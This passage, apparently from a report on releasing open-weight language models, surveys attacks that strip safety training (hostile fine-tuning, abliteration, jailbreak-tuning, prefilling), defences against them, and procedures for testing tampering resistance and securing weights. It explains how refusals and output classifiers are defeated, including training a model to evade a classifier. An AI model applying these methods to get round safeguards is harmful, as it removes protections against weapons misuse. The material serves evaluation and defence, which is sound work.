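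| Test set | Refusal training only | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Prefilling alone added at most ten points in these tests and did more damage to smaller models.

Some of these figures need qualifying. With TAR, the model answered 29 per cent of the HarmBench requests before any attack, so "below 10 per cent" does not hold there, and elsewhere the study gives 77 per cent instead of 33 for the same attack. The researchers also counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it. This inflates the results less than it might seem, because ten variants, chosen in advance using other requests, achieved on average 85 per cent of the full effect, and somebody with a private copy can try as many as they like.

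TAR resisted abliteration better than SEAM, perhaps partly because the TAR-protected model was less capable overall. Its score on general knowledge had dropped from 68.0 to 47.4 per cent. Kuo and colleagues tested only the version of TAR that protects refusals. The version that suppresses hazardous knowledge had better results in the original study and might resist abliteration better too, but RMU collapsed when Łucki and colleagues cancelled an internal direction, which is a reason for doubt.

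Kuo and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge that a model keeps from pretraining, which means an attacker often has to remove only the refusals. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in three other models: Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, and a Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard. Combining hostile system prompts with prefilling substantially increased harmful answers, as did removing the internal refusal pattern. SafeLM's safety training took place during pretraining, so starting earlier evidently isn't enough if the result is still a tendency to refuse.

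Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to the new attack. At each training step, ART abliterates a copy of the model at the layer where this does most damage, then adjusts the original weights so that the abliterated copy becomes worse at producing harmful text. On Gemma-3-1B, this lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93 to 49 per cent, but raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11 per cent. On the larger Llama model, ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning from 76.6 to 43 per cent and that of abliteration from 99 to 67 per cent, so an attacker can still get answers to most requests with abliteration, the easier method.

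### Stronger simulations and slower training

Another response is to simulate more powerful attacks. TAR has to run a new attack for every update, which makes long attacks very expensive. PATCHER runs one long attack, records how far it moved each weight, and reuses that displacement for many updates. If δ is the displacement, PATCHER minimises

α · S(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · S(θ)

where S measures how badly the model produces safe answers and α, between 0 and 1, divides the effort between the attacked weights θ + δ and the original weights θ. The mathematical analysis behind the method suggests that a defence trains less accurately when its simulated attacks are shorter than the real ones. This gives attackers an obvious reply, which is to train for longer than the developer did.

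PATCHER's headline result is that attacks succeeded on 18.2 per cent of requests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 56.0 per cent for the next best method, a reduction of 67.5 per cent. That was with the most favourable of three hostile datasets. With another, Toxic-DPO, success on the same requests fell only from 76.1 to 71.4 per cent. In both cases the next best method was plain safety training, which beat all three specialised defences in the comparison. PATCHER looks like real progress against some fine-tuning, but its protection depends heavily on the attacker's data, which the developer cannot control. The only results so far come from the team that designed it.

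Rosati and colleagues try to slow training itself, which they have also called locking. Their method, SpecDef, relies on the fact that the more sharply the error changes as the weights move, the smaller each training step has to be. Steps that are too large overshoot and make the model worse. If *L* is the greatest sharpness, the usual safe step size is 1/*L*.

A developer can increase *L* without changing what the model does. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 1,000 and the next divides by 1,000. The output stays the same, but a small change to the second layer now has 1,000 times the effect, and the error curves a million times more sharply in that direction. An attacker must then use training steps so small that they hardly change the rest of the model. SpecDef does this to the strongest directions in a few layers and compensates with an added layer. For ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b,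 this took less than 15 seconds.

The same paper proves that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and that the required increase is only proportional to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that slow training, so refining the same idea would not remove the weakness. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety, which aims to prevent accidental misuse, from security against someone trying to defeat the defence. They consider slowing training useful for safety but say that security will need a different kind of method.

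### Does a higher cost count as a control?

Nobody in this debate expects safeguards to be permanent. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal laborious. They also note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it isn't clear whether training can ever make removal slow or expensive enough to matter.

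If hostile fine-tuning of the example model takes 500 steps of 16,000 tokens, the attacker must process 8 million tokens. This requires roughly 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over three hours on one chip, and costs about $10 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. A defence that multiplies the number of steps by ten raises the cost to $100, which would stop almost nobody. A hundredfold increase raises it to $1,000, which is beyond the budget of the lone microbiologist in the hazard worksheet but trivial for the five criminals.

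The case for making safeguards harder to remove is stronger when one counts the people who could still remove them instead of the dollars it would take. If 1,000 holders of a model can strip its safeguards, and each has a one in 200 chance of publishing a stripped copy, publication is almost certain. If a defence left only 100 of them able to do it, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. With ten, it would be about 5 per cent. Tamirisa and colleagues also note that the law may expect developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, even if those precautions are imperfect.

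This argument fails at present because attackers can choose the easiest attack that works. Making fine-tuning take a hundred times as many steps excludes nobody if abliteration still succeeds on two requests in three. Developers also have to find a defence worth the loss in performance, since users who dislike a weakened model can download a competitor's. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by 10 points in one study and 20 in another, whereas the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered them by less than two.

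On this evidence, neither ordinary refusal training nor training against tampering can serve as a critical control point for deliberate misuse of published weights. That would change if a defence withstood both fine-tuning and training-free attacks by a separate team trying to break it.

These methods are better suited to preventing the accidental loss of safeguards than to stopping deliberate attacks, because the travel company won't raise the learning rate to defeat a safeguard or search for the internal pattern behind refusals. A defence that lasts for a few hundred steps could preserve the refusals through a short fine-tune. This is partly an inference, since the tests of TAR, SEAM and PATCHER concentrated on hostile data. The evidence for mixing in safety examples is more direct, though modest. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers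 19.7 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 31.8 per cent without them. A developer could publish such a set of examples alongside the weights at almost no cost.

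## Testing the model as others could modify it

A developer can learn how well its safeguards last only by attacking them. Tests of the official version show how the model behaves when its weights are unchanged, but a modified copy may behave very differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and gave it further training in biology, it scored above 20 per cent, which they took as the level of human experts.

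### Why the official version gives only a lower bound

A holder can run the official weights as they are or modify them first. If θ is the official set of weights, S the score on a test of hazardous ability, and M the collection of modifications a holder can afford, the most that anyone can get out of the weights is

max S(m(θ)), taken over every m in M

M includes leaving the weights unchanged, so the unmodified model's score, S(θ), is a lower bound on the maximum score over M. Testers get a closer lower bound if they try twenty modifications and keep the highest score.

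Trying more prompts closes little of the gap. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. To measure how much prompt testing misses, they suppressed the hazardous biology knowledge of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in eight ways, then attacked the resulting models with five methods that change only the input and six that tamper with the weights or activations. The table gives some of the multiple-choice scores, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

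| Protection | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who attacked the model only through its inputs would have reported 28 per cent for circuit breaking and concluded that it was nearly perfect. The fine-tuning attacks ran for at most 16 steps. TAR was the most resistant method, but the TAR model's text was not very fluent.

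The stronger of two hostile fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of 65 protected models, and a secret input attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve, which is useful even for a hosted model. Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds, which is roughly right for prompts. It doesn't give an upper bound for published weights, where the threat is tampering and a longer or cleverer attack may always do more. The experiment also covers only one original model, with 8 billion parameters.

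### A procedure for the test

No standard prescribes how to run a tampering test. The steps below combine the hazard worksheet with lessons from the studies in the rest of this section.

1. Choose the hazard and the actor. Since stripped copies spread, the relevant actor is the most capable person who might publish one, even if somebody else would misuse it.
2. Fix the attack budget beforehand: the number of training steps, the data, the money and the skill. A team that can stop whenever it likes the result will tend to stop early.
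3. Vary the type of attack and its settings. Fine-tuning on hostile and on harmless data, abliteration and supplied documents are a reasonable minimum. Tse and colleagues would add pruning (deleting some of the weights), quantisation, merging and distillation.
4. Record ability as well as refusal. A model that answers every dangerous request with nonsense has lost its refusals but may be of little use to an attacker.
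5. Repeat each attack with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples.
6. Report the worst credible result, which is the highest hazard score from any run that stayed within the budget and left the model useful.

Tse and colleagues note that outside auditors need access to the model's weights and internal states to do any of this. A developer that intends to publish the weights has little reason to refuse an auditor early access to them, as long as the auditor can keep them secure.

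### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI attacked it using what Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could fine-tune an existing model but not build a comparable one from scratch.

The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. Rewarding compliance with dangerous requests brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. For biology, the model also learned to use a web browser better and practised on biology questions. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a small system to find hidden text.

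The researchers compared the attacked gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. Its lead was clearest on a new test built from 52 laboratory procedures not available online. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

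Fine-tuning for cybersecurity made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below those of o3. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The official gpt-oss had not refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general ones such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. Someone could make that many attempts while searching published code for weaknesses, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

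OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

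The researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026) supports giving all models the same fine-tuning before comparing what they can achieve after adaptation. Other weaknesses made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried training gpt-oss on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

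The study also clarifies why OpenAI's data filtering seemed ineffective. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half. The attacked gpt-oss did about as well in biology as would be expected from o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. This is good evidence that halving the data achieves little, but much weaker evidence about the effect of removing nearly all of it.

All four comparison models date from 2025, and frontier models have improved greatly since, especially in cybersecurity. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. With that lag, open-weight models would have caught up with o3 by spring 2026. A developer releasing a model today could reuse OpenAI's method, but would need current comparison models and could not rely on the conclusion about gpt-oss.

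Comparison with existing models has another weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If every developer may publish a model that scores up to three points higher than the best one available, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points without anyone breaking the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that small increases can add up to a substantial one. A fixed critical limit avoids this problem because it does not change when competitors publish more dangerous models.

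### Measuring ability and refusal together

Developers can run a simpler test than OpenAI's with public software. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two scores:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers instead of refusing. The model's effective capability is accuracy multiplied by compliance, and the safety gap is the increase in effective capability when testers remove the safeguards. For example, a model with 70 per cent accuracy and 5 per cent compliance has an effective capability of 3.5 per cent. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95 per cent and leaves accuracy unchanged, effective capability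 rises to 66.5 per cent, a safety gap of 63 percentage points.

The toolkit removes safeguards by abliteration or by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. It also includes harmless training sets for testing accidents such as the travel company's. Dombrowski and colleagues studied Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with size, as one would expect if larger models know more and their refusals are no harder to remove. A developer therefore cannot assume that a test result from a small model holds for the largest model in the same family.

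A small gap can mean either that a model has little knowledge of weapons or that it has a lot and never refused requests, so developers should publish the score after removal as well as the gap. The product of accuracy and compliance is only an approximation, because the two are measured on different sets of questions. A fully compliant model with no relevant knowledge would still score 25 per cent by guessing.

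### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings, choosing new ones based on earlier results, for a total of about 7,560 trials. An evaluator program scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

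The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of general ability. Qwen3-8B started at 59 per cent, so it had to stay above about 53. Without this rule, the fine-tuning run that made it look most harmful cut its ability score to 18 per cent, so its answers had probably become much less useful to an attacker. The 10 per cent allowance is a judgement, because an attacker who wants help with biology may not mind if the model gets worse at mathematics. Raising the allowance to 20 per cent produced higher harmfulness scores.

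All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. A form of jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model to respond to a jailbreak prompt, gave the highest score on 14 of them and averaged 0.84. Ordinary hostile fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and low-rank adapters 0.81, so an attacker gained little from jailbreak-tuning or from training all the weights. Harmless fine-tuning also made models more harmful, but much less so.

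Hossain and colleagues then added seven defences to each of three base models. No defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Four of the seven made almost no difference on two of the three models. TAR reduced the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. These results agree with the less favourable of the earlier outside tests.

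The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. With its settings adjusted for this attack, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On one version of Llama, it reduced harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. Defences that fail against a determined attacker may still help a company whose training data contain a few harmful examples, although the benefit varies widely between models.

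The benchmark covers refusals, so it provides no evidence on data filtering. Most of its models are far smaller than a frontier model. In preliminary tests, low-rank adapters brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, slightly above the scores of the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. These tests give no sign that size protects a model's refusals.

### TamperTest and the course of an attack

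A test before and after an attack leaves out what happens in between. A safeguard that lasts for 400 steps is better than one that fails at step 50, even if both have failed by step 500. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore test the model every 100 steps and combine the results in a tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here t is the training step and T is the final step. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The reported values lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the run.

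Suppose two models begin with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.6, which gives a product of 0.45. When the safeguard fails, safety falls to 0.3 and the product to 0.18. If this happens after 400 of 500 steps, the average is

0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.18 ≈ 0.40

If it happens after 50 steps, the average is about 0.21. A test at the end alone would give both models 0.18.

Among eleven models, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini had the highest integral, 0.358. A Llama model trained against disturbances to its activations scored 0.321 and an undefended model from the next Llama release scored 0.316, a difference too small to mean much with only 100 questions per test. TAR had the lowest integral, given as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another part of the same study. Its safety averaged 0.917, but guessing on a four-choice test would give 0.75, because three-quarters of the answers would be wrong.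 A model that is wrong more than 90 per cent of the time has probably stopped giving usable answers, and TAR's average capability of 0.144 supports that explanation.

The integral is useful for comparing defences but is a poor basis for a release decision. An attacker can save copies of the model throughout training and keep the most useful one, so an average over the run understates the danger. For the example model, the developer should plot the hazard score at each step and look for its highest point.

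### Results that change on a second try

Even a carefully planned test can give misleading results if nobody repeats it. Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 study of fine-tuning, and a new team re-ran published attacks on TAR and representation noising (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). They used the same protected models and data as the original studies and, at first, the same code.

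The original code for representation noising presented the training examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. In the original study of TAR, two attacks failed completely and a third raised the hazardous biology score only to about 45 per cent. In the new runs, all three attacks raised the score above 60 per cent at least once, close to the score of the unprotected model.

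*Representation Noising* had itself reported that the random seed had a large effect. At the same learning rate, the defence survived three passes through the data with seed 17 but failed after one pass with seed 7. The main results used only one seed, the common default of 42.

An attacker needs only one run to succeed. If an attack succeeds in 30 per cent of runs, a single test run will usually miss it, and five independent test runs will all miss it about 17 per cent of the time.

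Small changes to the training settings also affected the results. TAR made the first updates in hostile training so large that they seemed to damage the model, and this damage looked like resistance. Qi and colleagues avoided this by starting with very small updates, increasing their size over 100 steps instead of 30, and then gradually reducing it. The attack then succeeded far more consistently. Attackers also got steadier results with a widely used public training program than with the code that came with the defences.

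The wording around a question could also change the result. The first public version of TAR scored close to 25 per cent on hazardous biology when testers asked plain questions and took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability. When they put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format, the model often replied in sentences, and grading those replies raised its score above 45 per cent. The model had therefore kept more of the knowledge than the standard test showed.

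TAR's designers independently released a second version that no longer had this weakness. But it often gave garbled replies to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8 per cent on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4 per cent for the unprotected model. It also complied with more general harmful requests than the unprotected model did. Testing it only on hazardous biology would not have revealed these problems.

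Qi and colleagues ask developers to say exactly which attacks a defence has withstood, rather than concluding that such defences are worthless. They compare this with ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. Developers making a claim about model weights could likewise state the kind of attack, the number of steps, the data and the number of runs.

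### How much testing a model needs

Running every attack on every model would waste effort. There is little reason to run a million-dollar attack on a billion-parameter model that scores close to chance on hazardous questions even with its refusals removed. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that current tests, mostly designed for closed models, do not account for the risks specific to open weights. They propose four approaches for proportional testing. Of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed, released from 2025 to April 2026, only one satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

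Proportionality limits both what a regulator can demand and what a developer can omit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) asks researchers to determine how much information a test must yield to be suitable, and whether a less burdensome one would be equally effective. Researchers could help by publishing the cost of their tests with the results. Che and colleagues found that different attacks often succeed on the same models. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in success across their eleven attacks, so a few well-chosen attacks may reveal much of what a longer list would.

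For the example model, computing is a weak excuse for skipping the test. TamperBench's nine attacks with 40 settings each make 360 runs. At about $10 in chip rent for a 500-step run, they would cost some $3,600. An attack as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, with 305 million tokens, would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations

or about 127 hours on one chip, for roughly $380. Actual costs may be several times higher. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the original attack at about $200, and the example model is more than fourteen times larger. Scaled up in proportion, five long runs would cost about $14,500. The original training took 800 chip-years, or about $21 million at the same rent, so all these runs together would cost less than a thousandth of it. Experts, test questions and attack data may well cost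 more than the chips.

It is sensible for the developer to start with attacks that take few resources, by removing the model's refusals and running a few short fine-tunes. If the model already exceeds the critical limit, it has failed, and longer attacks would only show by how much. If it stays far below the limit and has little general ability, the developer can reasonably stop. The developer can save longer attacks, which take more resources, for capable models that stay below the limit after the short ones.

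### Results for the example model

Suppose the developer trains an unfiltered and a filtered version of the example model. It tests both on 868 four-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which random guessing would score 25 per cent. It has set a critical limit of 40 per cent and, as food producers often do, a stricter operating limit, here 35 per cent, so that ordinary variation does not push a score over the critical limit. All these figures are invented.

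If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is 25 + 75*k* per cent. The critical limit therefore corresponds to knowing one answer in five.

| Version and condition | Score | Answers known | Operating limit (35%) | Critical limit (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, after tampering | 71% | 61% | Fails | Fails |
| Filtered, worst of five tampering runs | 33% | 11% | Passes | Passes |
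| Filtered, with documents supplied | 64% | 52% | Fails | Fails |

The unfiltered version fails by far, and the developer should not treat its refusals as a reason to publish it. The filtered version passes when it can use only what is in its weights. With 868 questions, the margin of error on its 33 per cent score is about three points either way, so its true score could be slightly above the operating limit but is very probably below the critical one. A test of 100 questions would have a margin of about nine points and could not rule out a score above 40.

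Five runs could also miss a successful attack by chance. If an attack had a 45 per cent chance of pushing the model over the limit in each run, all five runs would pass about one time in twenty. To rule out a chance of 10 per cent or more with the same confidence, the developer would need 29 passing runs. At the higher cost estimate, these would cost about $84,000, which a developer that has spent $21 million on training can afford.

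The filtered model scores 64 per cent when the prompt includes suitable documents, because filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. This result counts only if the actor could supply such documents. The lone microbiologist can find and read scientific papers, so for him the condition is credible and the model fails. The developer could test whether the model adds anything to the papers by giving them to people with training similar to his, with and without the model. Until it does, 64 per cent is the worst credible result for this hazard.

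The developer has not tested combining fine-tuning with supplied documents, merging the model with another one trained on biology, or attacking it for longer than the budget allowed. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed to defeat a safeguard changes with a model's size, so results from small models are an uncertain guide to the right budget. Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge, but the hazard worksheet requires a test of help with planning. There are no results for the worksheet's other rows, and a pass in biology does not show whether the model would help with cyberattacks or how often the travel company's version would still refuse.

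As with a safe rating, the developer could claim that the filtered weights stayed at or below 33 per cent on this test in five fine-tuning runs of stated length on stated data, with no documents supplied. Another team with the weights, the questions and the attack data could check that claim.

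## Deciding who gets the weights

A developer can use a tampering test to learn what someone with access to the weights could get its model to do. It then has to decide who may have the weights, and it has options besides publishing them or keeping them private.

| Option | Who holds the weights | Controls that remain | What would end them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | The developer | Refusals, filters, account checks, monitoring, withdrawal | Theft of the weights |
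| Hosted fine-tuning | The developer | Data screening, output checks, monitoring, withdrawal; refusals may weaken | Theft, or letting customers download the altered weights |
| Vetted use of a hosted model | The developer | Identity checks, logs and withdrawal, often with looser filters | Theft, or an approved user who shares the account |
| Vetted download | The approved holders | Contracts, audits and the holders' own security | A leak from any one holder |
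| Free download | Anyone | Controls in the weights and outside the model | Tampering, for most of those in the weights |

A staged release moves through several of these options in turn, with the controls of whichever stage it has reached. If the last stage is a free download, the service controls end there.

Vetting customers is much safer when the developer keeps the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and either company can close the account of a customer that misuses them. Once an approved organisation has downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw access. If 50 organisations hold copies and each has an independent one in 100 chance of leaking its copy within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent.

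### Protecting the weights from theft

Every hosted option depends on nobody stealing the file. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies
5. the top-priority operations of those agencies

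RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems, reducing the number of people with access, and using chips that keep the weights encrypted in memory. RAND wrote that protection against the most capable attackers would need far more investment over the following years.

Developers have committed to security well below the top level. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Anthropic's security standard for its most capable models, in force from May 2025, covered attacks by criminals and most insiders but not targeted attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy containing that standard. These commitments are statements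 of intent that outsiders have little means of checking.

One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the example model's developer allowed only 100 kilobytes a second, copying the 200-gigabyte file would take 23 days, giving the security team time to notice. A thief who first quantised the file to 50 gigabytes would need about six days.

A developer that intends to publish its weights needs this protection too. Even if it publishes the filtered version of the example model, it must keep the unfiltered version private, along with the copies that testers have stripped of their refusals or trained on hazardous biology. A thief would find any of these more useful than the published version.

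### Fine-tuning on the developer's machines

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the developer can screen the training data, test the altered model before anyone uses it, and check and log its answers afterwards.

Screening is the least reliable of these. The experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that it can miss examples that teach only obedience, and Casper and colleagues list detecting deliberately disguised data as an open problem. A customer can choose examples that are harmful only in combination, which a screener that reads them separately will miss. Tests of the altered model can catch some of these cases, but only if the testers happen to try the kind of request the customer has in mind.

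Output checks and monitoring do not depend on the model's own refusals, so they still work after the fine-tune. If a hosted fine-tune removes the refusals entirely, the chance that a dangerous request gets past the output classifier and the monitoring team, at the miss rates assumed earlier, is

1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

A rate of 0.01 for the hosted model is ten times the original 0.001, but a copy stripped of its safeguards and run on a private machine answers every time. The hosted model's true rate would probably be higher than 0.01, because a customer who can retrain the model can also train it to phrase its answers in ways the classifier does not recognise.

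Tinker, a fine-tuning service run by Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, gives customers more freedom than some other services do. They can supply their own data, training loops and loss functions (the formulas for the error that training reduces). In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, the company concedes that this allows worse misuse than a service that only answers questions. It argues that the risk is still lower than that of publishing the weights, because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access, and that customers get most of the benefits of openness. The claim about risk is sound as long as customers cannot take the altered weights away. The company has a commercial interest in the claim about benefits, because it sells hosted fine-tuning.

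A developer can also offer hosted fine-tuning as a trial before publishing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer will usually not want to restrict the fine-tuning data in such a trial, because it hopes to see how people would misuse the model once the weights are public. They add that, without restrictions, malicious users would have little reason to disguise what they are doing. But malicious users who expect the weights in a few weeks have little reason to use a monitored service when they can wait. The trial's logs are therefore better evidence about accidents and careless misuse than about planned attacks.

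### Copying a model through its answers

Protecting the weights does not stop distillation, in which an outsider trains another model on the original model's answers. The new model can imitate abilities that the answers display, such as a way of working through a programming problem. The outsider does not get the original weights or any knowledge that never appears in the answers. Refusals and output filters therefore limit what an outsider can distil as well as what they can read.

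The second model may already know things that the first does not. Suppose the example model's developer filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, and a collector distils the example model's planning skill into a model trained on unfiltered data. The resulting model could have both the hazardous knowledge and the planning skill, and no control on the example model's weights would prevent this.

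Usage limits can slow down someone collecting a model's outputs for distillation. At two million tokens per account per day, collecting the billion tokens in the earlier distillation example would take one account 500 days, or 50 accounts ten days. A monitoring team might notice 50 accounts asking similar questions in bulk. But anyone who has the weights can generate the same text unobserved. Developers already commonly train on data from open models. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its own model, Inkling.

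### Split, locked and encrypted models

Three technical proposals would let people run much of a model themselves while the developer keeps some control. Casper and colleagues treat them as possible steps toward an open release, since none lets a user run the full model independently.

In split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The user cannot get an answer without the server, so the developer can still refuse, count requests or stop. Splitting slows answers because each token needs at least one exchange between the two computers. If an exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer from the example model spends at least 50 seconds on communication alone. The developer loses control when someone rebuilds the missing layers, either by calculating them from what goes in and out or by training substitutes. Attackers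 can easily do this when the private part is small. Researchers have mostly studied splitting for other purposes, such as running large models on small devices, and nobody yet knows how the effort of rebuilding the hidden layers grows with the size of the model and the share withheld. No one has demonstrated split deployment as a safeguard at frontier scale.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which check that they have permission before running it. Everyone who wants to run the model needs such a chip, and someone has to maintain the permission system as models and hardware change. The lock fails if an attacker gets the unprotected weights out of the chip. Tse and colleagues describe a related idea, in which the chip manages the key to encrypted weights, and say that these methods have not been demonstrated at the scale of a frontier model.

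Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. For example, it can add an encrypted 3 to an encrypted 4 and get an encrypted 7. A developer could publish an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted, so users would have to send each request through its service first. The calculations are so demanding that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues. The example model is more than a thousand times larger.

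None of the three is ready to protect the example model. For now, a developer that wants to share some access and keep some control has to choose among the hosted and vetted options.

### Green, yellow and red

The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework sorts models into three zones according to the risk that remains after safety measures:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, both for the official version and for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of the effects.
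- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by the sites that host the model. The developer releases the model in stages, restricts it to vetted users, or hosts it while considering publication.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, for instance in help with biological weapons. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

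The green-zone test is the most useful part because it covers modified copies. A model is not green if copies stripped of their safeguards are dangerous, even if the official version refuses everything dangerous. Tse and colleagues also say that a model with published weights should count as reaching a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted model.

They do not say how much lower. Developers should consider together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be yellow this year and green next year if, for example, more suppliers start screening DNA orders. That is reasonable in principle, but without numbers two careful teams could put the same model in different zones, and a developer eager to publish could argue for green. A measured limit, such as the example model's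 40 per cent, would leave less room for such arguments.

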